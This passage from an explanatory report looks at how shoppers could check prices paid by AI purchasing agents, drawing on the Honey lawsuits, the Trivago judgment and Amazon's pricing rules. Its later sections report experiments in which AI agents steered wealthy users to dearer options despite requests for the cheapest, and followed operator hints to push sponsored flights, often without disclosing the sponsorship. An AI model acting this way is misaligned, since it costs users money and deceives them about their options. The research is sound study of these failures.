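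Their new complaint, filed on 5 January 2026, quoted the contracts. Dell's, for example, pays the creator whose link a buyer last used to reach its site during the session of the purchase. The creators added the two cable purchases and a statistical simulation to show that each of the 11 plaintiffs must have lost at least one commission.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026). PayPal had argued that a creator's ID was only a short string of characters with no value of its own. Freeman replied that one could equally describe cash as "letters and symbols printed on paper". PayPal also argued that many of the sales would not have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. Freeman accepted that this might be true, but said it would affect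 how much PayPal owed, not whether the creators could sue.

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that PayPal took anyone's money. Judges also disagree about the law. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed computer fraud claims over RetailMeNot's extension, partly because shoppers had actively chosen to use it during the purchase. Freeman found the Honey case different because Honey allegedly opened its hidden tab even when users were trying to dismiss the extension. A trial is tentatively planned for late 2027, according to the Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal*.

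### Why the British shoppers lost

The British shoppers' case, *Campbell v. Honey Science*, was about the coupons. PayPal told the court that 6.8 million people in Britain had used Honey to look for savings since the start of 2020.

Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed the case three times. In August 2025 the judge found Honey's advertisements too vague to form a contract and noted that the shoppers, who were relying on California law, had not alleged any misconduct in California. According to Mealey's *U.K. Plaintiffs' Restitution Claim For 'Honey' Discount Losses Dismissed* (2025), the judge next found that the shoppers had asked for restitution, which returns what a defendant gained at the plaintiff's expense, but were really seeking damages, which compensate for a loss. California's unfair competition law does not allow damages.

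The shoppers then asked for the commissions Honey had earned on their purchases. On 15 June 2026 Pitts dismissed the case for good, finding that the shoppers had "received some benefit from the purchase" and had failed to connect the commissions "to what they actually lost", as Black reports. Black wrote for the legal newspaper *The Recorder*, but Orrick, the law firm that represents PayPal, hosts the copy cited here. Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026) gives the same reason for the dismissal.

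In the grinder example, the user who paid $114 instead of $96 lost $18 to the store. The store paid Honey $5.70 under an agreement between the two companies. Honey would still have earned $4.80 if it had applied the better code. If no code had existed, the user would have lost nothing, yet Honey would have earned $6 on the full price. The commission is therefore a poor measure of the user's loss, and returning it would not restore the $18. The judge also considered Honey's commission agreements lawful, according to *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens' Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (Mealey's, 2026).

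The shoppers couldn't get a court order to change Honey's practices either, because they had not said they still used it or planned to. Their privacy claim failed because they had installed Honey to monitor their shopping and had not explained what was so intrusive about the data it collected.

The case ended without a finding on whether Honey applied the best codes, so PayPal can't fairly cite the result as proof that its users got the lowest price.

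The creators' losses were easier to identify than the shoppers'. Freeman described a "one-to-one correspondence" between replacing a creator's ID and diverting the commission. Justin Tech Tips could point to the $2.45 it earned without Honey, but a shopper would have to work out the value of a discount they were never shown.

Another case brought by shoppers, *White v. PayPal*, may still produce a ruling on the coupons. The plaintiffs allege that Honey favored partner stores' codes and gave users "inferior discounts, or no discounts at all", according to Goldman's *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised if Your TOS*. In February 2026, Judge Pitts refused to send 10 of the 12 plaintiffs to private arbitration. PayPal had not shown that they agreed to it, partly because it kept poor records of its sign-up pages. The case was still going in June.

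### Penalties from Google, the networks and the stores

In 2025 Google changed its Chrome Web Store rules to bar extensions from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. According to MegaLag's August 2026 video, Honey responded by turning on cash back at nearly all its partner stores. The rate was between 0.1% and 1% at close to 70% of the stores with cash back. A 0.1% rate gives the user 12 cents on the $120 grinder. The rule may prevent extensions from earning commissions for nothing, but it doesn't require them to find the best discount.

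Three affiliate networks acted within two weeks of each other, as PPC Land recounts.

| Network | Date in 2026 | Action against Honey |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Advertising | 12 January | Expelled it, cutting off about 2,000 stores |
| Impact.com | 16 January | Suspended its account and removed it from the marketplace where stores find partners |
| Awin | 21 January | Suspended payments and access to new stores' programs |

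Rakuten readmitted Honey by May, after Honey adopted new software for following stand-down rules. The complaint cites internal emails suggesting that Rakuten had known about violations since 2020. Networks earn money from the sales they police, so they have a reason to keep a large extension in business.

Honey had about 35,000 partner stores in December 2024 and just over 28,000 by August 2026, according to tracking data in MegaLag's video. Apple was one of the stores that left. Honey's Chrome users fell from more than 20 million to 14 million by July 2025. Its database shrank from about 90,000 codes, mostly because it lost codes collected from users. Some of the lost codes were leaked ones that ordinary shoppers should not have had, but a user who relied on Honey may now miss legitimate discounts too.

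Other coupon tools have faced similar accusations. Creators sued Capital One over its Capital One Shopping extension, and a federal judge in Virginia allowed their claims to proceed in June 2025. The bank settled in September without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the extension had taken the creators' commissions. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported allegations that Phia, another shopping extension, had taken credit for sales it had not generated.

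### From Honey to purchasing agents

A purchasing agent paid by sellers could cost its user more than Honey did. Honey appears after the user has chosen a product and a store, so the most harm it can usually do is miss a discount there. An agent also chooses the store, so it could leave out a cheaper seller, as a comparison site paid by sellers could.

A retailer could control which coupons a user sees even if the user's agent tries to be loyal. If the retailer sends its prices directly to agents, it could leave its 20% newsletter code out of the data, and the agent would truthfully report that it had found no better offer. The agent could reduce this risk by also checking the retailer's public pages and, with permission, the user's email for codes.

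The alleged treatment of testers matters to anyone who audits agents, because an agent's operator could also recognize a test from a new account or an unusual pattern of purchases. Sampling purchases from ordinary users who consent would give more reliable results. Auditors would also need to repeat the audit, because an operator that keeps its rules on its own servers can change them the day after a test.

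A user could check an agent's claim that it found no better code only if the agent recorded every code it tried, where each came from and whether it worked. The record should also list the commission on the sale and any codes the store had asked the operator not to use. The user could verify some of the codes, but would have to trust the operator about the store's requests.

An independent auditor could inspect the relevant source code to check whether Honey follows stand-down rules. According to Awin, Honey offered to pay for a network or another outside party to do this. To find out whether stores had withheld coupons, the auditor would also need Honey's agreements with those stores and a history of the codes Honey had removed.

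## Trivago and the independence of price comparison sites

A user who doubts a purchasing agent's choice may check it on a price comparison site. Most of these sites are free to use and earn money from the sellers they list, as Honey does, so they can have the same conflict of interest as the agent. An Australian court examined this conflict in unusual detail in a case about Trivago, a German website that compares hotel prices.

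Trivago collects offers for the same hotel from booking sites, travel agencies and sometimes the hotel itself. In television advertisements, it told Australians they could easily "find the ideal hotel for the best price". In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the company for misleading its users.

### How Trivago chose the highlighted offer

For each hotel, Trivago highlighted one offer in large green type. It showed three more beside it in smaller type, and users had to click "More Deals" to see the rest. About 93% of clicks went to the highlighted offer.

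Booking sites paid Trivago for every click, whether or not the user then booked a room, and each site bid how much it would pay. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the judgment that found Trivago liable, the ranking worked roughly like this:

1. Trivago collected each booking site's price for the hotel and its bid.
2. It removed offers with a bid below a secret minimum. It also removed offers that it expected to earn too little, given how likely users were to click on them.
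3. It multiplied each remaining bid by an adjustment. Trivago described this as a measure of the quality of the booking site's own page, but the court would not accept that description without evidence.
4. It combined the adjusted bid with the room price and a few other figures, such as the hotel's average past price, into a single score.
5. It highlighted the offer with the highest score.

Trivago kept the weights in the score confidential, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $1 of payment per click counts as much as $4 off the room price. A booking site that charges $200 and pays $3 per click then ranks as if it charged $188. One that charges $196 and pays $1 per click ranks as if it charged $192, so the comparison site highlights the $200 room.

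The two sides' computer scientists disagreed about how much the payments mattered. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a program to predict which offer Trivago had highlighted. The payment per click accounted for 53% to 59% of the prediction, and the room price for no more than 1%. Trivago's expert, Parkes, instead varied the prices and payments to see how the highlighted offer changed. By that measure, price accounted for 46% to 60% of the influence and payment for 34% to 45%.

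Both results can be correct. Expensive offers had little chance of winning, so the offers that did have a chance were priced nearly the same, and the winner depended on the payment. Parkes compared this to choosing an apartment. Renters may seem to care more about natural light than rent, but only because they don't visit overpriced apartments, and the ones they do visit all rent for about the same amount. Judge Moshinsky saw no need to choose between the methods, because the payment was "a very significant factor" even by Parkes's measure.

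Using data from three days in four cities, the experts agreed that the highlighted offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. In 95.9% of those cases, the highlighted booking site was paying more per click than the cheapest one. The highlighted price was within 1% of the lowest in 63.1% of listings and more than 10% above it in about 11%.

A more expensive offer can be better value if it includes breakfast or free cancellation. Parkes checked 85 listings and found that the highlighted offer and the cheapest one usually differed in such ways, and that the differences tended to favor the highlighted offer. But Trivago's ranking did not use these differences. Parkes suggested that booking sites with better offers could afford to pay more per click, so the payments were an indirect sign of quality. This argument is plausible, but Moshinsky rejected it because neither expert knew how booking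 sites decided what to bid. Parkes also hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, or included offers that Trivago had removed for paying too little.

### Crossed-out prices and the penalty

Trivago showed a higher price in red above the highlighted offer, and crossed it out until late 2018. Travel Weekly reported that often one price was for a standard room and the other for a luxury room. If the standard room costs $200 and the luxury room costs $320, crossing out the $320 suggests a saving of $120, although the guest gets no discount on either room.

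Trivago appealed and lost in November 2020. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Moshinsky ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had argued for at most A$15 million, and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. The judge also barred Trivago for five years from presenting a highlighted offer in Australia as the cheapest or most attractive one when it wasn't.

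Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked about 57 million times on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest. About 3% of clicks led to a booking. The parties estimated that these users booked rooms for A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. Trivago had no record of what each offer included, so some of the extra money may have paid for better terms.

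The A$37 million works out at a little over A$20 per booking, which few guests would notice. Trivago gained more than its users lost because it collected a payment for clicks even when nobody booked. It earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from those clicks than it would have if the same users had clicked on the cheapest offers.

### When the benchmark hides a lower price

Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $200, and three booking sites were selling the same room on the same terms.

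| Booking site | Price | Payment per click | Where the comparison site shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $3 | Highlighted |
| B | $190 | $0.50 | Behind a "more deals" button |
| C | $180 | Nothing | Nowhere |

A user who compares the $200 the agent paid with the highlighted offer finds no gap. The full list shows an overpayment of $10, but it understates the true loss of $20 because the comparison site leaves out sellers that don't pay it.

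A site can also mislead by leaving out prices that nobody would choose. Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne (2016), in *Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure*, studied how a comparison service could discourage buyers from checking its competitors. A rational buyer uses the prices seen so far to estimate the saving from visiting another site, and keeps searching while that expected saving is greater than the cost of the visit. A site that shows its lowest price but hides some of the others can make a lower price elsewhere look unlikely.

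The method worked less well on people, who were more likely to stop searching when they saw a longer list. But an AI agent that calculates the expected saving from searching further could be vulnerable to it. Hajaj and colleagues proposed the method without claiming that any company used it.

### How commissions can raise everyone's prices

Commissions can also raise prices, and a list of current offers would not show the increase. Ronayne (2015), in *Price Comparison Websites*, models a market where several shops sell an identical product. Inactive buyers always use the same shop, unless its price exceeds what they are willing to pay. Active buyers compare prices at the shops they know about, or at all the shops if a comparison site opens. For each sale, the site charges the shop a commission that buyers can't see.

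The commission can't rise without limit. If it is too high, shops stop undercutting one another, nobody has a reason to switch, and the site earns nothing. In the model, the most the site can charge is

commission = (most a buyer will pay − shop's cost) × share of inactive buyers

Suppose five shops each buy a coffee grinder for $60, no buyer will pay more than $160, and 70% of buyers are active. The commission is then $100 × 30% = $30. If each active buyer knew two shops before the site opened, Ronayne's formulas give these average prices:

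| | Active buyers | Inactive buyers |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison site | $87 | $97 |
| With a comparison site | $98 | $128 |

Active buyers now see all five prices instead of two and still pay more, because no shop will sell for less than its $60 cost plus the $30 commission. Opening more comparison sites doesn't help, because each active buyer visits only one site and every shop lists on all of them. A site that cut its commission would earn less per sale without attracting more visitors.

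Ronayne makes the important assumption that active buyers already compare at least two shops without the site. In an earlier model by Baye and Morgan, each buyer has only a single local shop until the site opens, and the site then lowers prices. Having only one shop is a poor description of online shopping, where buyers can easily visit another. Ronayne also assumes that buyers use only one comparison site. British data gave this some support, since up to 89% of users did so.

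The share of active buyers also affects commissions and prices. If a comparison site made shopping around so easy that 90% of buyers became active, the commission in the example would fall to $10 and active buyers would pay less than $80. However, a single site that could choose the share would stop at 50%, where it earns the most from commissions.

Ronayne argues that sites would compete more effectively by offering discounts to buyers. According to a summary from the Berlin School of Economics, publishing the commissions would do less to increase competition, because buyers have little reason to care about a fee that the shop pays.

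### Evidence in favor of comparison sites

Britain's CMA took a more favorable view of comparison sites in *Digital comparison tools* (2017), which studied those for car and home insurance, energy, broadband, flights and credit cards. It concluded that the sites save people time and should lead to lower prices by making suppliers compete harder. It found that competition between the sites was mostly effective, and found no evidence that they made it easier for suppliers to charge inactive customers more. The sites worked best for car insurance and worst for broadband, where they couldn't get data such as actual speeds.

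The CMA also found that commissions were lower than many suppliers' costs of winning customers directly. This is a good objection to applying Ronayne's model to those suppliers, because the shops in the model don't advertise, so the commission is purely an extra cost. If a $30 commission replaces $40 of advertising, prices could fall.

But the CMA's finding doesn't show what prices would have been without comparison sites. *Competing Sales Channels* (Ronayne and Taylor, 2018) shows that a larger comparison site can strengthen competition among the sellers listed on it while weakening competition between the site and the sellers' own shops. Prices can rise as a result.

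Comparison sites can still save an individual user money. Even in Ronayne's example, a buyer who uses the site pays $98 on average instead of $128. Checking a price against the site can find a cheaper shop, but it can't show whether commissions have raised prices at every shop.

### Price-parity clauses and Amazon's rule on outside prices

Two comparison sites can honestly report the same price because a price-parity clause forbids the seller to charge less elsewhere. The CMA had "strong concerns" about clauses that stop suppliers from offering a better price on one comparison site than on another. If a site with a 20% commission imposes such a clause, a rival charging 10% can't attract buyers with lower prices, so a user who checks both sites will find the same price.

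Until 2019, according to the FTC, Amazon's contracts expressly prohibited sellers from charging less elsewhere. Amazon still has a rule that can have a similar effect. A seller can lose eligibility for the Featured Offer, which Amazon's main purchase button selects by default, if its price with shipping is above the lowest one Amazon recently found at another reputable retailer. Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ* gives the example of a garlic press that costs $10.99 elsewhere. Amazon may hold even a nearly identical press from another brand to that price. Amazon doesn't name the retailers it checks.

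Suppose a seller buys coffee grinders for $70 each. Amazon charges $30 in fees per sale and another retailer charges $10, so the seller lists the grinder at $120 on Amazon and $100 on the other site, and makes $20 per grinder on either site. It sells 100 grinders on Amazon and 20 on the other site, for a total profit of $2,400. Amazon then finds the $100 price and removes the seller's offer from its main buy button. The seller has three choices.

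| Response | Profit on Amazon | Profit elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both prices and sell only 20 on Amazon | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| Cut the Amazon price to $100 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Raise the other price to $120 and sell only 5 there | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The seller's best choice is to raise its price on the other site. An agent then buys the grinder on Amazon for $120, and a user who looks elsewhere also finds $120. As with price-match guarantees, the check correctly clears the agent. But it also makes Amazon's price look competitive, even though the seller would have charged $100 on the other site without the rule.

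The same doubt applies to Keepa's record for the board game Catan, where Amazon's price matched the threshold it bases on other retailers' prices. Without Amazon's rule, the game might have been cheaper elsewhere.

The rule can also lower prices. If the seller made most of its sales on the other site, it would be reluctant to raise its price there and might cut the Amazon price instead. The rule's overall effect depends on how many sellers respond in each way.

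### Amazon's defense and the court cases

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023. The FTC and the attorneys general of 18 states and Puerto Rico say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). In 2024, Judge John H. Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but allowed the case to proceed (Fortune, 2024).

Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. A shopper who pays $120 for a grinder through the main button and then finds it for $100 elsewhere may feel cheated, so Amazon has a legitimate reason not to promote the more expensive offer. But the rules could still cause the harm the FTC alleges, because the shopper would be just as satisfied if the outside price rose to $120.

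MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026) reports that, in a separate case brought by California, Amazon argues that its conduct can't be blamed for what Walmart, Target and Costco charge because they set their own prices, and that the state has not shown an effect across the market. The first argument is stronger when a retailer buys the goods and sets its own price than when one seller sets the price on both sites, as in the grinder example. In August a California judge refused to order Amazon to stop the alleged price-fixing before trial because the state had not shown that it was still happening, according to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*.

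The FTC has to estimate what prices across a whole market would have been without Amazon's alleged price floor. Law360 reported that the agency told the court in March 2025 that it could describe only parts of what the world would look like without it. A user checking one purchase is even less likely to work out what the grinder would have cost.

Chun is due to hear the FTC's case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Both sides filed motions in October and answered each other's on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a California judge called the planned January start of that state's trial unrealistic, and that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the later trials must also wait, so the March date could still move. No court has yet decided whether the rule raised prices.

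### What to ask before trusting a benchmark

The CMA recommends that comparison sites keep their information up to date and explain how much of the market they cover, how they rank offers, how they make money and when commercial relationships affect the results. A user needs these details before using a site to check the price an AI agent paid.

A site's coverage of sellers matters most when the site shows no price lower than the agent paid. If the site lists only sellers that pay it, the user should also check a few others, such as the hotel's own website. Even when the list is incomplete, a lower price on the site is useful evidence that the agent could have paid less, provided the price was available on the same terms when the agent bought.

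Which price to use as the benchmark depends on how the comparison site ranks offers. The user should sort by total cost and open the full list, because the site may have been paid to show an offer first or largest. In an ACCC example, Trivago highlighted an A$299 room while a cheaper deal was available under "More Deals".

If the same booking sites pay both the agent's operator and the comparison site, both may leave out the same cheap seller, and the check won't reveal the agent's mistake. A price tracker funded by subscribers, or a friend's search on the seller's own site, would be a more independent benchmark.

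An old price on a comparison site can make a good purchase look like an overpayment, or the reverse, as can the gaps between a price tracker's checks. Trivago reused prices for up to four hours because requesting every price live would have slowed its site and overloaded smaller booking sites. When a user clicked "More Deals", Trivago requested new prices and kept them for up to 30 minutes. A user who checked at 14:00 might therefore have seen a highlighted price from 10:00 beside other offers from 13:45. Users can see the current price by clicking through to the booking site, but this helps only if they do so when the agent buys.

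## Experiments in which AI agents chose dearer options

Most checks described so far compare prices for the same product. An agent can also cost its user money by choosing a more expensive product, and these checks will not detect this if the shop charges everyone the same price for it. Researchers have studied this in simulated shops, where they set every price and so know exactly what the agent passed over.

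### Changing the price or changing the product

Price discrimination means charging people different prices for the same thing, and personalized pricing is one form of it. Northeastern University's page on a 2014 study distinguishes price discrimination from price steering, in which a website manipulates the products a shopper sees. Suppose a shop sells a basic coffee grinder for $105 and a better one for $180. Charging one customer $120 for the basic grinder is price discrimination. If the shop instead puts the $180 grinder at the top of that customer's search results and the $105 one at the top of a neighbor's, that is price steering, and each grinder still costs the same for both customers.

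In the best-known early case, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the travel site Orbitz was showing more expensive hotels to Mac users, according to The Conversation's *Buyer beware online shopping prices vary user to user*. A Mac user who booked one of those hotels could have then found the same room at the same price on another computer.

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, looked for both practices on 16 sites in 2014. They first compared the results real people saw, but couldn't tell why these differed because they didn't know the people's shopping histories. According to TechCentral, they then created accounts that were identical except for one attribute, such as the browser or operating system.

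Northeastern University's *Study: some online shoppers pay more than others* (2014) reports that most of the tests found neither practice. Priceline changed the order of hotel rooms based on a user's past clicks and bookings, but the researchers didn't count this as steering because the order was unrelated to price. Expedia and Hotels.com did steer some users toward cheaper products and others toward more expensive ones as an experiment, which Expedia confirmed to the researchers (Science News, 2014). This resembles Instacart's price tests, except that the sites varied the products rather than the prices.

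Shoppers can scroll past a website's first suggestion, but a purchasing agent chooses for them, and it may have much more information about them than Orbitz had about its customers.

### Richer and poorer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents choose differently for rich and poor users. The agents had to find a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado and a PhD program in computer science. Each task had 200 options at fixed prices. Flights cost $91 to $883, and insurance cost $85 to $1,350 a month.

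The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, to cover every combination of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Sixteen were wealthy and 16 were short of money, and the two groups were otherwise the same. Every user made the same 20 requests for each task, none of which hinted at income. With 13 models and 13 levels of access to personal data, that comes to

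32 users × 20 requests × 3 tasks × 13 levels of access × 13 models = 324,480 trials

plus several hundred trials in which the agent knew nothing about the user.

In each trial, the agent searched the options and recommended five. The researchers averaged the five prices, then compared the averages for wealthy and poorer users. In the main version, the agent could choose whether to look up the user's profile. Six of the models looked up the user's finances every time.

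| Model | Flight gap | Insurance gap, per month | Flight gap with financial data blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | Too few valid results | −$4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | −$2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | −$5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | Too few valid results | $8 |
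| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | −$11 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | −$1 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | $6 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | −$2 |

A positive gap means that the model recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. Eight of the 13 models did this in every task for which they had enough valid results.

Compared with the trials that used no personal data, personal data raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones. For insurance, it raised the average price by $172 for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for poorer ones, though the $14 drop is small enough to be chance.

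Larger models were not safer, and within the GPT-5 family the gap in recommended flight prices between the two groups grew from $13 for the smallest model to $107 for the largest. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but recommended similar flights to both groups, so an agent can have this information without acting on it.

### Requests for the cheapest option

A quarter of the requests asked for the cheapest option. When those requests were for flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended tickets averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's discussion section incorrectly describes the $208 difference between the groups as the distance from the cheapest ticket. Each figure also averages five recommendations, so even a list of the five cheapest tickets could have averaged more than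 the $91 minimum.

The agents rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed price against anything else. They usually offered the more expensive ticket without mentioning a cheaper one. The researchers suspect the models took "cheapest" to mean the cheapest ticket suitable for someone that wealthy.

Giving a price limit in dollars worked better than an instruction without a number. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

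### What blocking personal data did

Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gap, as the table shows. Blocking other parts didn't narrow it and sometimes widened it. Hiding the user's employment from GPT-5.5 raised its insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

Users may not realize how much financial information an agent can get from sources other than a profile. In another version of the test, the agent had no profile but could read an inbox of ten emails. One email, about taxes, mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. With the whole inbox available, the flight gap was about a third as large as with the profile. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, the gap rose to $248, more than with the profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a larger gap under this limit, and the model nearly always opened the two emails about money. No model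 showed a clear gap when it could see only the subject lines.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found a similar weakness in travel choices. Hints that a user might like more expensive options could lead models to accept extreme prices for extra features.

### The $91 ticket and the $601 ticket

Priyanshu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one trial. A user asks for the most affordable flight to Chicago, and an agent without access to the user's data returns a $91 economy ticket. When given access, the agent finds three emails about finance and recommends a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket is still available.

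Suppose the user lets the agent buy the $601 ticket and then checks its price. The airline charges everyone $601 for it, so the benchmark price equals the paid price and the agent passes. But this user wanted the cheapest flight, which makes the counterfactual price $91 and the loss $510. In the formula for a price check,

price gap = $510 + ($91 − $601) = $0

The check's error exactly cancels the loss. A check against all 200 tickets would find the $91 fare and correctly fail the agent.

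The earlier airfare checks compared only similar tickets, which is fair to an agent whose user asked for business class. Here the agent chose the cabin, so comparing fares only within that cabin hides its mistake. A checker therefore needs the user's original request to tell which features the user wanted and which the agent added.

### Whether a richer user wants a better seat

Users' likely preferences could innocently explain much of the gap. An executive who asks for "a flight" may well prefer a nonstop one with more legroom, and a good human assistant would take that into account. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthy users might be happier with the more expensive options. For open requests like this one, a $198 gap doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

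On open requests for flights and insurance, personal data moved wealthy users' recommendations up by 36 percentile points in the price range and poorer users' down by only 2. This difference is somewhat suspicious, because an agent that sold more to people who can afford it would produce the same result. But so would an agent whose usual recommendations were already cheap, since it would have little room to go lower.

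The innocent explanation is much weaker when the user has asked for the cheapest option. A wealthy person may want a cheap ticket for many reasons, such as an employer's travel policy, and doesn't have to explain them to the agent. If the user seems likely to enjoy business class, the agent can recommend the $91 ticket and mention the business-class one.

Cheaper recommendations can also be bad for the user. In the insurance task, wealthy users tended to get plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying). Suppose an agent saves a poorer user $100 a month by choosing a plan with a $4,000 higher deductible. A year of serious illness could leave the user $2,800 worse off, while a check of the premium alone would show a $1,200 saving.

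The experiment probably exaggerates how clearly an agent can recognize wealth, because its users were either rich or struggling and their inboxes contained ten revealing emails rather than thousands of ordinary ones. The researchers also didn't test follow-up questions, which real users can ask. The cheapest-option results are still strong evidence that personal data can lead some models to disregard an instruction, because the users' requests and the available tickets were identical.

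### Sponsored flights

The flights in the next experiment were so similar that a better seat can't explain much of why models chose more expensive ones. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favor them, but did not require it to.

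A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai that day. The options were two economy flights from New York with similar departure times. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, a difference of at least $501. Even so, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

| Model | How often it recommended the sponsored flight | Average extra cost per user |
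|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | $620 |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | $530 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | $380 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | $280 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | $210 |

The last column assumes that users take the advice and that prices are in the middle of their ranges, so the sponsored flight costs about $750 more.

The models also received information about the user's job or circumstances. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people such as surgeons and executives, and 49% of the time to people such as fast-food workers and single parents. A surgeon can more easily afford the extra $750 but gets almost nothing for it. Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations differed greatly between the two groups, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the difference.

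The site's operator had told the models to favor the sponsors, and the experiment measures how readily a model follows such a hint at the user's expense. Much of the blame would belong to an operator who gave that hint, but models differed widely in how they responded to it. The size of the commission affected their advice less consistently than the cost to the user did, so an operator might not need a large commission to get biased advice.

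Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in most cases, but it often increased them with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, whose rates rose above 90%.

In a second test, the user asked by name for the cheaper flight. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. When models brought it up, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops.

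*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten openly available models and two OpenAI models from the original study. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the roughly 71% that the original results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. The grading method also affects the measured rate, which was 4.7% in an early attempt where the AI model grading the answers often ran out of space before giving a verdict.

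Maier and colleagues also found a simple defense. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' average rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell to 1.0%, and the two OpenAI models never recommended it. This defense works by showing the user both prices, so it helps less when the user wants the agent to buy without asking.

Approving each purchase may not protect users who see only what the agent shows them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or an AI agent that promoted sponsored titles. A fifth of the books, selected at random, were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with the agent, and most didn't notice the promotion. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

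### ACES, a simulated shop

An agent can also choose badly when nobody has told it what to promote. Allouah and colleagues built a simulated shop called ACES to find out what influences agents' choices. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers used real Amazon listings but randomly changed their positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They created 500 pages for each of eight product types and asked the agent to pick a product to suit a typical person.

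They then calculated how much more a seller could charge for a product without losing sales if one other thing about its listing changed.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

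By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to choose a product for $213 in the top row as the same product for $100 in the bottom row. The exact figure is doubtful because the experiment rarely changed prices that much, but the model clearly favored the top row. The researchers assigned positions at random, so being in the top row was not a sign of quality. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price, but position still had some effect.

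The "Sponsored" label in ACES made all three models less likely to choose a product, whereas most models in the flight experiment favored the sponsor. This is probably because the ACES label was on a shop's page, where an agent can treat it as advertising, while the flight experiment mentioned the sponsorship in the operator's instructions, which models learn to follow. An agent that discounts a shop's advertisements may therefore still promote its operator's partners.

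ACES is also the source of the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to pick the cheapest of otherwise identical listings. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 10% discount 32.5% of the time, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Some models noticed the lower price but rejected it on the grounds that it might be a display error or that the other listings had the "standard" price.

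### PriceBench and New York hotels

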